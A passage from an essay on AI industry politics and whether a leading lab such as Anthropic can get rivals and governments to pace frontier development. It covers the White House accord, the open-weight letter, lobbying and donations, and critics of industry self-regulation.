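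The accord resembles Amodei's first step, as he has pointed out. But the president had gathered the companies at the White House after a series of alarming safety failures, and either his involvement or the failures could explain why rivals signed. Signing also required little of them. The second step would be more burdensome, and in November Amodei was still outlining the legislation that might require it (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In a follow-up, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

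Outsiders had asked for this years earlier. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and no leading developer paused. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026 the models had changed as well as the person asking, so rivals' different response may not be due only to the request coming from a competitor instead of campaigners.

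Amodei's November essay gives the most concrete account so far of how a leading company influences its rivals. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, though he names no practice that spread this way. The method depends as much on being an attractive employer as on having the best model. He says it works better for the leading company, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

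The dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, shows that a lead may bring little influence over rivals whose interests differ. In the summer of 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict these models. Huang does not run a frontier lab, but Google, OpenAI and dozens of others signed. Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline. Amodei wrote that he had never called for a ban and considered the less capable open models a public good, but that he wanted tighter control of dangerous capabilities and of advanced chips. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* noted that Anthropic was arguably the strongest AI lab in the world at the time. It did best on most independent benchmarks but could not persuade either of its main rivals to join it.

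### Whose interests the influence serves

Most research on the AI industry's political influence does not compare companies at the frontier with those behind it. Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how companies bend regulation to their own advantage. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, and thirteen described direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that this would lead to weak rules or none. Interviews cannot measure how often these methods succeed.

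The European Union's AI Act suggests that a developer can gain influence through its government's backing as well as by being ahead in AI. OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system, and the law as passed does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default. But Mistral, a much smaller French company, lobbied for lighter rules in 2023 with the French government's support.

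Companies behind the frontier can also seek influence through political donations. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have funded Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in early 2026. Commercial success at the frontier helps pay for such donations, but a venture capital firm like Andreessen Horowitz can make them too.

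Critics say that the companies mainly want rules that suit them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf also points out that a slowdown would come while Anthropic was winning. The same suspicion applies to OpenAI and Google. Both say they want national or international standards, and both opposed SB 1047, the strictest American AI bill to reach a governor.

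Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly acted against its own commercial interest, citing its support for SB 53, its strict safeguards against biological misuse, the delayed release of Mythos, its refusal to sell to companies based in China, and its dispute with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions hurt the company a great deal, although he thinks other considerations forced several of them. OpenAI objected to SB 1047 on the grounds that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that Congress should set the rules. This argument is respectable, but a company that hoped for no rules at all could also make it.

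A developer's sacrifices are good evidence that it means what it says, but they don't show that it has leverage. Anthropic lost a great deal in its quarrel with the Pentagon and won no change in policy.

Leicht also thinks a frontier developer is one of the few organisations that can credibly warn of a near-disaster, because it sees how people use its models and has a commercial reason not to exaggerate. He expects opponents to discount those warnings if the developer campaigns for particular laws, so he advises Anthropic to do less politics. He was writing before Mythos. In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and four months later his administration took the abilities of its models seriously enough to restrict who could use them. Evidently, officials can act on a danger they can test for themselves even if they distrust the developer.
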